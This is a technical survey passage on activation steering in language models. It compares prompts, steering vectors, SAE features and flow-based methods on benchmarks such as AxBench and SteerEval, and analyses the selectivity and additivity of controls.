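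In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activation at the token where the model had just written it, and left the written text unchanged. This gives an exact prediction: if the activation holds a variable the model computes from, the model should apply the next move to the flipped value. It did so 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in other directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards a particular answer.

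They then steered the same kind of model with a function vector, made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens). In the 80% case, the vector produced the target state 64% of the time. The two methods' effects on behaviour look similar, but at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the bit, so it did not write directly to the variable they had found.

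Shih and colleagues also compared the methods on two ordinary language tasks, past tense in Qwen and translation into Spanish in Llama. They gave each model prompts with scrambled examples and tried to restore the right answer by changing the activation at the last token. The table gives each method's effect as a share of the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones.

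| Change at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a correct prompt, chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore worked by making a much larger change than the model normally makes at that point. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length worked as well or better, including one for a different task, so the premise that nothing else about $v$ explains the change fails for Qwen.

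These results don't rule out a variable for "translate into Spanish" somewhere else. The scrambled examples remained in the prompt, where later layers could attend to them again, and the information may be spread over several tokens. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and one layer per model. They chose each layer because steering worked well there.

### When a handle is enough

For many purposes the inner workings don't matter. A company that wants politer replies can test a vector on its own traffic and keep it if customers find the replies politer. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic school of interpretability research that judges methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. They object that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. The NormBank vectors, for example, pass every test with the original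 lettering but fail when the letters change. Joshi and colleagues accept that some uses require less than others. Steering may need only the right group of directions, even if nobody can separate the concepts within it, while editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual components.

A handle is too little to go on in at least four situations:

- Someone leaves the control running on new kinds of text, where nobody has tested it.
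- A developer wants to remove a concept entirely, and must know that the model has no other route to the same behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends disabling the suspected part and comparing the loss with that from disabling random parts of the same size.
- An auditor uses a vector for honesty to decide whether the model represents a statement as true.
- A safety team uses steering to estimate what users could bring about through prompts alone.

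Evidence about a model's inner workings can also improve steering. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) gave a model the prompt "Talk in prose. What is time?" and replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the same prompt asking for verse. They measured how much this raised the probability of the verse reply relative to the prose reply, repeated the test for every head, and steered only the heads with the largest effects. In three models, this worked better than choosing heads by how well a probe could read the concept from them.

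The four kinds of control differ in how much their users know about what they are changing. Finding out whether any of them changes its own concept without disturbing others requires separate tests with several concepts at once.

| Control | What a person changes | What is known about it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model reads | The wording has a plain meaning, and the model reaches its new state by its normal computation | The effect depends on the rest of the text, and the model may give the request little weight |
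| Steering vector | The activation, by a fixed amount at chosen layers and tokens | The change in activation causes the measured change in output | The vector may push towards a letter or an already favoured answer, and high strengths damage the text |
| Clamped SAE feature | The activity of one learned component | Which texts activate the feature, and which tokens its direction promotes | The feature may detect the concept without controlling it, and other features may carry the same concept |
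| Bottleneck concept | The model's own score for a named concept | The model computes its output from this score by a known rule | The score may carry other information, and a side channel may carry the concept past it |

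## How well a single control works

A control for formality works if the replies become more formal, still answer the question and still read well. Each is easy to achieve at the expense of the others. A vector with no effect leaves the reply relevant and readable but no more formal, while one that is far too strong may make the model repeat a formal word such as "hereby" instead of answering.

### Scoring a steered reply

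Researchers usually have a second language model grade the replies. In *AxBench*, the benchmark that set the pattern in January 2025, the judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which counts as zero if any of them is zero. Some invented replies show why an ordinary average would be misleading.

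| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, not formal | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "Hereby" forty times | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Partly meets every condition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good answer, slightly formal | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

A reply that ignores the control can score higher on an ordinary average than one that partly meets every condition, so a method could do well by doing nothing. With the harmonic mean, the reply that ignores the control scores zero.

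A reply that scores above 0 must score at least 1, because the lowest marks it can have are three ones. If a method averages 0.24, at most 24% of its replies scored above 0.

### Prompts against vectors

*AxBench* covers 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, a language model wrote a prompt asking for it, and the researchers made several kinds of steering vector from 144 example texts. They tried 14 steering strengths on half of the test instructions, kept the best one for each concept, and scored it on the other half. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

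| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was clearly the most effective method. At least 44% of the prompted replies must have scored above zero, against at most 24% for difference-in-means. Probes were among the best detectors but among the worst controls, which supports the earlier warning about reading and writing directions. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at one layer of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698). On the larger model, the score for prompting rose to about 1.07, and ReFT-r1 did not match that increase.

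This is partly because the concepts are labels of SAE features, and many are narrow. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, rejected the list for their own tests because labels like "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" fit few prompts. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) raises a related problem with the training examples. The benchmark takes a model's ordinary reply as the example without the concept, and has another model edit the concept in. This works for mentions of a landmark, but it works less well for a preference for early rewards. Asked to choose between one cake today and two cakes in two days, the model replied that a language model can't eat cake. That reply doesn't choose to wait, so it contrasts poorly with an edited reply that prefers the cake today.

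The scoring can also miss damage caused by steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that the benchmark checks for unwanted effects only by measuring instruction following and fluency, so a fluent reply with a new factual error could still get the top score.

Later work has improved the scores for activation steering. Jørgensen and Hansen re-tested SAE features at 20 strengths each and concluded that the features can outperform simple baselines, though a prompt has no strength setting to tune. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than difference-in-means on AxBench, but lower than prompting. On tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, the same method scored higher than prompting in all three models.

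### Following a path instead of adding a vector

An ordinary steering vector moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, dropped both restrictions. Their method, FLAS, attaches a small network to one layer of the model. The network takes an activation $h$, a time $t$ and a written description $c$ of the concept, and computes a velocity $v(h, t, c)$, which gives the direction and speed of the next movement. Steering then takes $N$ short steps from the model's own activation $h_0$:

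$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right).$$

The total time $T$ sets the steering strength. If the velocity $v$ were the same everywhere, the steps would add up to $Tv$, as in ordinary activation steering. Because the network computes a new velocity after each step, the path can curve and can differ between tokens.

Jin and colleagues trained the network on replies expressing about 16,000 concepts. They tested it on 100 concepts absent from the training data, with three steps and $T = 2$ throughout.

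| Method, on unseen concepts | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer (computes one vector from a description) | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS beat prompting by a wide margin on the smaller model. Its lead on the larger model was 0.022, which is too small to mean much, given that the FLAS score on the smaller model was itself uncertain by about 0.05 either way. The two methods were also tested on different concepts, because the prompting scores come from earlier papers whose list of unseen concepts was not public. Prompting gained far more from the larger model than FLAS did, so these results give little reason to expect FLAS to win on even larger models.

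The bends in the path seem to matter. With a single step, the score on the smaller model fell from 1.015 to 0.837, which was still above prompting. Ten steps gave 1.020. In the ten-step version, the late steps pointed in similar directions and the early ones pointed elsewhere. The overall movements at different tokens had an average cosine of 0.29, where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they point the same way, as they would with a constant vector.

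Increasing the steering strength also causes fewer problems with FLAS. On the larger model, the concept score kept rising up to $T = 4$, twice the longest time used in training, while fluency and instruction following stayed high. But on the smaller model, fluency had dropped to about 0.85 out of 2 at $T = 4$.

FLAS falls between a prompt and a vector. It changes activations, but it starts from the kind of description a prompt would contain. It also needs a separately trained network for each model, with 98 million parameters for the smaller Gemma. Its results do not show that a better fixed vector would beat prompting.

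### Choosing where to read the concept

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) kept the fixed vector and improved the method for finding it. They worked with 512 concepts: fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and favourite places. To find a direction for the fear of marriage, they asked a model to comment on 400 statements, and in half of the prompts they also asked it to play someone afraid of marriage.

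Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, and the best one to read depended on the concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors read at the first of these tokens succeeded for 75% of fears, compared with 10% at the third. For moods, the third token did better, with 99% compared with 73% at the first. At each layer, the researchers therefore read the token with the most attention to the request. Attention is the weight a layer gives each earlier token. Choosing tokens this way raised average success from 49% to 78%.

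Davarmanesh and colleagues also changed the labels. Asking a model to play someone afraid of snakes strongly affects its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly affects its answer to "What color is the sky?", yet the usual method labels the concept as equally present in both prompts. They used the amount of attention as the label instead, and success rose to 95%. The gain is less dependable on bigger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the new labels lowered success from 83% to 72.5%, though with three times as much data the two kinds of label did about equally well.

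The 95% comes from a more generous test than AxBench. A judge decided only whether each reply showed the concept, without scoring fluency or relevance, and the researchers kept the best result from up to ten strengths for each question. Ten independent tries that each succeed 26% of the time would also produce at least one success in 95% of cases. The improvement over the older labels is still real, because those labels averaged 78% even with the longer list of strengths. The researchers did not compare these results with prompting.

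### From broad intent to exact wording

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether narrow concepts put vectors at a disadvantage. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has three domains, each with three levels of increasingly specific requests.

| Domain | Level 1: what to express | Level 2: how to express it | Level 3: exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
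| Language features | More redundancy | Paraphrase at once | Include "(i.e.," |
| Sentiment | Enthusiasm | Celebratory emphasis | Include "hooray" |
| Personality | Autonomy | Self-directed choices | Include "self-authored" |

Each level of each domain has eight concepts, for a total of 72. Each concept has 70 questions for making vectors, 5 for choosing the strength and 30 for testing. Each training question has two answers that differ as little as possible except in the concept. A language model wrote the material and people checked it. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 4 for concept, instruction following and fluency.

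Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt, one of which included three example pairs, against difference-in-means and RePS, a method that trains a vector on the pairs of answers. These are the harmonic means for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
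| Prompt with examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

Overall, prompting is well ahead, but nearly all of its lead comes from the lower levels. With a broad request, the four methods are practically level. With exact wording, difference-in-means does no better than leaving the model alone. (In their text, Xu and colleagues give its fall as 2.76 to 0.07. The scores in their results table average to 3.00 and 0.09, which is the same collapse.)

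Vectors beat both kinds of prompt in several cases. For broad language features in Gemma, difference-in-means scored 2.98 and the trained vector 2.82, against 2.72 for the plain prompt and 2.60 for the prompt with examples. For personality at the second level, the trained vector scored 3.48 and the better prompt 3.27. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, vectors often beat the plain prompt at the first level, but the prompt with examples beat them on everything at that level except language features in Qwen.

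Two methods can have equal harmonic means but different strengths. At the first level in Gemma, the difference-in-means vector averaged 3.02 for the concept alone, compared with 2.66 for the plain prompt, but its poorer answers cancelled that advantage. Someone who wants a pronounced effect and can accept rougher text might reasonably choose the vector.

A difference-in-means vector probably can't produce "hooray" partly because it pushes every token the same way, while a reply needs that word only once, at a suitable point. The way difference-in-means finds its direction must also contribute to the failure, since RePS also finds a single vector and reached 1.92 on exact wording. In practice, steering is hardly needed at the third level, because anyone who wants a particular word in a reply can ask for it.

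### Too little, enough and too much

All these comparisons depend on the strength, which the researchers chose by trying many values. Fan and colleagues looked at what happens over the whole range. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts each, at up to 45 strengths, and collected 1.4 million replies. A language model sorted these into three groups:

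- Under-steered replies lack the concept.
- Successful replies express it and answer the prompt coherently.
- Over-steered replies no longer answer the prompt coherently.

For the question "What is machine learning?" and a vector for emojis, the three kinds of reply would be a plain definition, a definition with some emojis, and a long row of emojis. In a sample of 600 replies, the labels agreed well with those of three human judges.

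As the strength grows, under-steering becomes steadily rarer and over-steering more common, so success rises and then falls. Suppose that 10% of replies show the concept at a low strength, 70% at a medium one and 95% at a high one, while the share of coherent replies drops from 95% to 80% to 20%. If coherence is independent of whether a reply shows the concept, the success rates are about 10%, 56% and 19%.

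The height of the curve depends on the kind of concept. The table gives results for difference-in-means as shares of all steered replies, including those at strengths far too low or too high. Fan and colleagues excluded cases where the model expressed the concept without steering.

| Model | Surface form (emojis, capitals) | Type of content (a warning, a question back) | Persona or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
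| Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% | 21% | 20% |

This agrees with SteerEval that vectors are worst at surface details, although the most abstract concepts did slightly worse than the middle group.

The range of strengths that works also varies in position and width. For some concepts, a small increase in strength goes from too little steering to too much, while for others a wide range works. In Qwen and Gemma, vectors made from probe weights needed roughly 20 times the strength of difference-in-means vectors, but in Llama the probe-weight vectors needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed in Qwen and Gemma. A strength chosen for one model or method therefore does not carry over to another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the usual way of choosing the strength largely heuristic. A matching prompt lowers the strength a vector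 needs, as the experiments with summaries showed, but someone still has to find the new value.

### Angle and length

Part of the difficulty is that one number controls two changes, because adding a vector usually alters both the direction and the length of an activation. Let $s$ be a steering direction of length one, $r$ the length of the activation, and $\gamma_0$ the cosine of the angle between them. After adding $\alpha s$, the new length and the new cosine are

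$$r' = \sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r\gamma_0 + \alpha^2}, \qquad \gamma' = \frac{r\gamma_0 + \alpha}{r'}.$$

The same strength has different effects on activations of different lengths. Take two activations at right angles to $s$, one of length 10 and one of length 50, and add a vector of length 10 to each.

| | Short activation | Long activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before | length 10, angle 90° | length 50, angle 90° |
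| After adding the vector | length 14.1, angle 45° | length 51, angle 79° |
| After rotating to 45° instead | length 10, angle 45° | length 50, angle 45° |

The vector turns the short activation four times as far as the long one, and also makes it 41% longer.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that lengths were fairly uniform at the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma.

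They also tested whether a concept is encoded in the direction of the activations or in their length. For truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they trained one probe on the full activations, one on activations rescaled to length one, and one on the lengths alone. The first two were about equally accurate and the third did little better than guessing, so the information about these concepts is almost entirely in the direction.

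### Steering by rotation

If the direction is what carries the concept, a natural idea is to turn the activation towards $s$ and leave its length alone. Any activation $x$ is the sum of a part along $s$ and a part at right angles to it. If $u$ is the direction of the second part, with length one, then

$$x = r\left(\gamma_0\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma_0^2}\; u\right).$$

Spherical steering replaces the cosine $\gamma_0$ by a target $\gamma$ and keeps everything else:

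$$x_{\text{new}} = r\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; u\right).$$

A target of 0.7, for example, puts every activation at about 46° to the steering direction, wherever it started. In the terms used earlier for formality, this is setting, while turning every activation by the same number of degrees would be a push. But what the person sets is an angle at one layer, not how formal the reply sounds. (Turning towards several concepts at once raises further problems, which belong with the use of several vectors.)

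Rotation gave good control but became unstable when the target was high. Aparin and Gaintseva compared it with addition, choosing the strength of addition separately for each token so that both methods reached the same angle. At high targets, pure rotation sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and lowered scores on a general knowledge test. Addition did much less harm. The researchers then rotated the activations to a cosine of 0.7 and made them 20% longer. Perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

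One possible reason is that rotating an activation from a right angle to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the part at right angles to $s$ to 71% of its former size. That part holds everything the model had worked out about the text apart from the concept. Reaching the same cosine by addition leaves it intact and makes the whole activation 40% longer. Aparin and Gaintseva offer a similar explanation, that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. This can't be the full explanation, because these models rescale each activation before it enters a layer, so the next layer gets the same input whether or not the activation is longer. The extra length may help mainly by reducing the relative effect of what later layers add.

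Keeping an activation's length fixed therefore doesn't guarantee better text. Adding an ordinary vector and then shrinking each activation back to its old length gave much the same results as adding the vector without shrinking. All of these tests used a single layer, three quarters of the way up each model, and the best combination of angle and length may be different at other layers.

### The same vector on different inputs

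Even when the angle is controlled, a steering vector works better on some prompts than on others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* explains this variation by proposing that each prompt has its own ideal steering direction. The researchers estimated this direction by running the model on a prompt with and without a request for the concept and subtracting one activation from the other. A steering vector is an average over many examples, so for any single prompt it points partly along that prompt's ideal direction and partly perpendicular to it.

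The sideways part is only partly error. When the researchers shrank it step by step in Gemma-2B, it took more steering strength to make the concept appear, but the text stayed coherent at higher strengths. They argue that the sideways part mixes in other concepts, which help the target concept on some inputs and hinder it on others.

If prompts with similar ideal directions responded alike, one could choose the strength for a new prompt by looking up what worked for a similar one. The researchers recorded the strength at which the concept first appeared for each prompt, and compared this across pairs of prompts. Similarity between the ideal directions didn't predict similarity in the required strength (the correlation was −0.034). They take this as evidence that one can't predict the outcome for a single prompt from such directions. A noisy measurement of when the concept first appears would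 produce the same null result, so the experiment with the sideways part is stronger evidence for their explanation.

Prediction is easier once the model has begun to write. Fan and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Generate the first six tokens with the vector in place.
2. Run the model on the same tokens without the vector.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers, including how far they differ and whether the difference points along the steering vector.
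4. Give these measurements to a classifier that predicts too little, success or too much.

The classifier's F1 score for each outcome is the harmonic mean of the share of its predictions that were right and the share of actual cases it identified. For difference-in-means vectors, the average F1 over the three outcomes was about 0.8 on concepts the classifier had seen and 0.72 on concepts it had not. It identified 87–93% of over-steered replies. Its most common mistake with successful replies was to label them under-steered, which it did for 20–37% of them. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens, and the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

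This reduces the computation needed to find a strength for each prompt. Fan and colleagues ranked the candidate strengths by predicted success, then generated full replies for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first that worked. They found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating 11% as many tokens. Unlike prompting, this still takes a lot of computation for one reply and requires a judge to recognise success.

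## Selectivity, independence and additivity of controls

All these scores measure only the concept being steered. A person who steers a story towards positive sentiment probably also wants it to stay in the past tense and on the same subject, and may want separate controls for those. To find out whether the controls work separately, one has to steer each concept in turn and measure the effect on all the others.

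The table gives invented results, expressed as changes in log-odds, for a model with three controls. "Domain" means the kind of text, such as news or science.

| Control used | Sentiment | Tense | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tense | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Domain | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Selectivity is the degree to which a control changes only its own concept, so it compares the numbers in a row. Independence is the degree to which a concept responds only to its own control, so it compares the numbers in a column. If $S_{ij}$ is the change in concept $j$ from the control for concept $i$, Mueller and colleagues define the two scores as

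$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \ne i} |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \ne i} |S_{ji}|}.$$

For sentiment, selectivity is 4/1.5 ≈ 2.7 and independence is 4/3 ≈ 1.3. For domain, selectivity is 3/2 = 1.5 and independence is 3/0.5 = 6. The sentiment control is the most selective of the three, but sentiment is the least independent concept, mainly because the tense control moves it by 2.

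Both scores can exceed 1 because the denominator leaves out the target's own change. A score of 1 means the unwanted changes add up to as much as the wanted one. The scores also depend on the number of concepts measured. If the sentiment control also moved a fourth concept by 0.5, measuring that concept would lower the control's selectivity from 2.7 to 2.

Two controls are additive if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the sentiment control moves sentiment by 4 and tense by 1, and the tense control moves sentiment by 2 and tense by 5. If the controls are additive, using both moves sentiment by 6 and tense by 6. Controls can therefore be additive even when each one also moves the other's concept.

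Controls can also be perfectly selective and independent without being additive. Take an activation of length 10 and two steering vectors at right angles to it and to each other, one of length 5 for sentiment and one of length 10 for tense. Later layers rescale activations to a standard length, so suppose that the strength of a concept is the component along its direction divided by the total length. Adding only the sentiment vector gives sentiment a strength of 5/√125, or about 0.45, and adding only the tense vector gives it a strength of 0. Adding both gives 5/√225, or about 0.33, so the tense vector reduces the sentiment vector's effect by about a quarter.

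### Why effects can add up and still spill over

If a steering vector $v$ changes the log-odds of concept $j$ by $r_j \cdot v$, where $r_j$ is a fixed vector, as in a linear probe, then the effects of any two steering vectors add, whatever their directions. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that additivity holds whenever the rest of the computation is affine (a fixed weighted sum plus a constant) over the activations in question.

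For the control to be selective, the sentiment vector must also be at right angles to $r_j$ for every other concept. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses the same kind of approximation to explain why pushing one SAE feature disturbs others. The push changes every later feature whose sensitive direction lies partly along it, so the disturbance is wider when there are more such features.

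Additive controls can be useful even if they aren't selective, because a person can use some of them to cancel the side effects of others. Suppose that effects in the invented table also grow in proportion to strength. If someone sets the sentiment control to 1 and the other two to −1/6, tense changes by 1 − 5/6 − 1/6 = 0 and domain by 0.5 − 3/6 = 0. Sentiment still rises by 3.5, an eighth less than without the correction. This works only for concepts that someone has thought to measure.

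Whether effects add also depends on the scale, as with probabilities and log-odds. Mueller and colleagues take their test for additivity from *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data* (Xu, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on finding out which genes interact. Suppose 80% of cells survive the loss of one gene and 50% survive the loss of another. If the two losses act independently, 40% of cells survive both. The death rates don't add, since 20% and 50% sum to 70% and the combined rate is 60%, but the logarithms of the survival rates do.

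### Measuring separation without steering

Steering every feature and measuring every concept takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use correlational measures instead. These only require running the model on labelled text and comparing its features with the labels.

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, takes the feature that correlates best with each concept and averages those correlations. A score of 1 means that some feature tracks each concept perfectly. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give a more detailed picture. They train a classifier to predict each concept from all the features and record how much it relies on each one. This gives four scores, plus a fifth for the number of features:

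- Disentanglement is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept.
- Completeness is high if predicting each concept takes only one feature.
- Informativeness is high if the classifier predicts the concepts accurately.
- Explicitness is high if a simple classifier does as well as a complicated one.

Disentanglement is one minus an entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If a share $p_k$ of a feature's importance goes to concept $k$, out of $K$ concepts, the feature scores

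$$D = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_K p_k.$$

With four concepts, a feature scores 1 if it matters for only one of them, 0.5 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all four. Completeness applies the same formula to how a concept's importance is spread over the features.

A representation can do well on some of these scores and badly on others. Eastwood and colleagues describe one in which every number is a different mixture of all the concepts. A linear classifier can undo the mixing perfectly, so informativeness and explicitness are as high as possible, but disentanglement is zero.

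### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues tested whether good correlational scores lead to selective steering. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is labeled active, past, negative and fantasy. They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

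Because the grammar controls each label, the researchers could also correlate two of them. They raised the correlation between "science" and "positive" in the training data from 0 to 1 by including more positive sentences about science. An SAE trained on such data might merge the two labels into one feature.

They used two models, Pythia-70M with 70 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with about 2 billion, and trained four kinds of SAE on the models' activations:

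- ReLU SAEs are the basic kind described earlier.
- Top-K SAEs keep only the most active features for each token, 128 in this case.
- SpADE computes a feature's activity from the distance between the activation and a learned point, which suits concepts with irregular shapes.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the differences between the activations for pairs of sentences, so their features represent changes.

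The comparison also included SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, and linear probes trained on the labels. The probes had the highest MCC until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9, when their scores fell sharply. The SSAEs' scores stayed steady even at a correlation of 1. All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features therefore seemed to track a single concept, but each concept was spread over several features.

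Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. They thought that if it failed, it would probably be because one feature was too small a part of its concept to have much effect.

But the disentanglement scores may be too high. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tested such measures on artificial representations of known quality. The disentanglement score of a representation that mixed the concepts together rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of concepts. An SAE has far more features than this study has concepts, so its high score could come partly from its size.

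The MCC has a similar weakness, because among many random features some will correlate with any label by chance. With half as many features as examples, the MCC reached 0.83 on pure noise. Mueller and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing the best features on the training sentences and calculating the correlations on the test sentences.

### One feature moves several concepts

The steering experiment had these steps:

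1. For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", find the SAE feature that correlates with it most strongly.
2. Clamp that feature at five times the highest value it reached on the training sentences.
3. Read the log-odds of every value of every concept from the model's final layer, using probes, and subtract the log-odds without steering.
4. Compute selectivity and independence, ignoring other values of the steered concept, because making "news" more likely has to make "science" less likely.

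Contrary to the researchers' expectations, steering generally raised the log-odds of its target, but it also affected many unrelated concepts. The table gives the average scores, with the best score for any feature or concept in brackets.

| SAE and correlation in training data | Pythia, selectivity | Pythia, independence | Gemma, selectivity | Gemma, independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
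| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K, 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| Top-K, 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.76 (1.25) |
| SSAE, 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| SSAE, 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.72 (1.21) |

Every average is below 1, so the unwanted changes typically added up to more than the wanted one. Summing over many values makes the side effects look larger than they are. For "positive sentiment", the sum includes two values of voice, two of tense and four of domain, and a shift in tense counts once for "past" and again for "present". If a feature for positive sentiment scores 0.29 on selectivity, these eight values move on average 43% as much as the target. At 0.84, the figure is 15%. Even 15% matters to someone who wanted the tense left alone,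 but in most cases the target still moves further than any other value.

The type of SAE affected selectivity more than the correlation in the training data did. ReLU SAEs were the least selective in nearly every comparison. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 made Top-K features less selective in Pythia and more selective in Gemma, and there was no clear pattern overall.

One could object that the researchers picked features that detect a concept, since such features often don't control it. They therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the probe's answer. These features moved the targets much further, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

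### Pairs of features

To test additivity, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added the resulting changes, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. They did this at five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's maximum, and measured the effects on "science" and "positive sentiment". The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly. The $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was at least 0.98 in all 24 combinations of model, SAE, correlation and concept, and 1.00 in 20 of them.

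This result was almost certain in advance for the SSAEs, because their features and the linear probes are both at the final layer, with nothing non-linear between them. The ReLU and Top-K results are more informative because those features are at a middle layer, so their effects had to pass through several non-linear layers before reaching the probes. But $R^2$ mostly reflects large effects, so it could be high despite errors at low strengths.

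The features in this experiment therefore barely interacted, yet they were not selective. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a lack of interaction between two concepts' features doesn't establish that the concepts are separate in a model. To establish that, researchers have to steer one concept and measure the other.

The near-perfect sums may not hold for larger models or more than two controls. Ma and colleagues studied Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on tasks such as making verbs agree with their subjects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features, removed random subsets, and fitted a formula with one effect per feature. On many tasks, the formula left little unexplained. For verb agreement in Mistral, the typical unexplained share was 2%, compared with 12% when they split the same activations along randomly rotated directions, so additivity depends partly on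 the choice of directions.

Steering was much less additive than removal. In Llama-3.1 8B, Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions and measured the overall effect on 1,400 exam questions. A simple sum of the directions' effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding a term for every pair reduced this only to 39%. The difference from Mueller and colleagues' results could come from the larger number of controls, the larger model, or measuring performance on questions instead of reading a linear probe.

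### Beyond probes and four concepts

Probes measure only indirectly what a model will write. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe identified its own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the other concepts. However, they used ordinary sentences for this check, and the probes may be inaccurate on activations where a feature has been clamped at five times its natural maximum.

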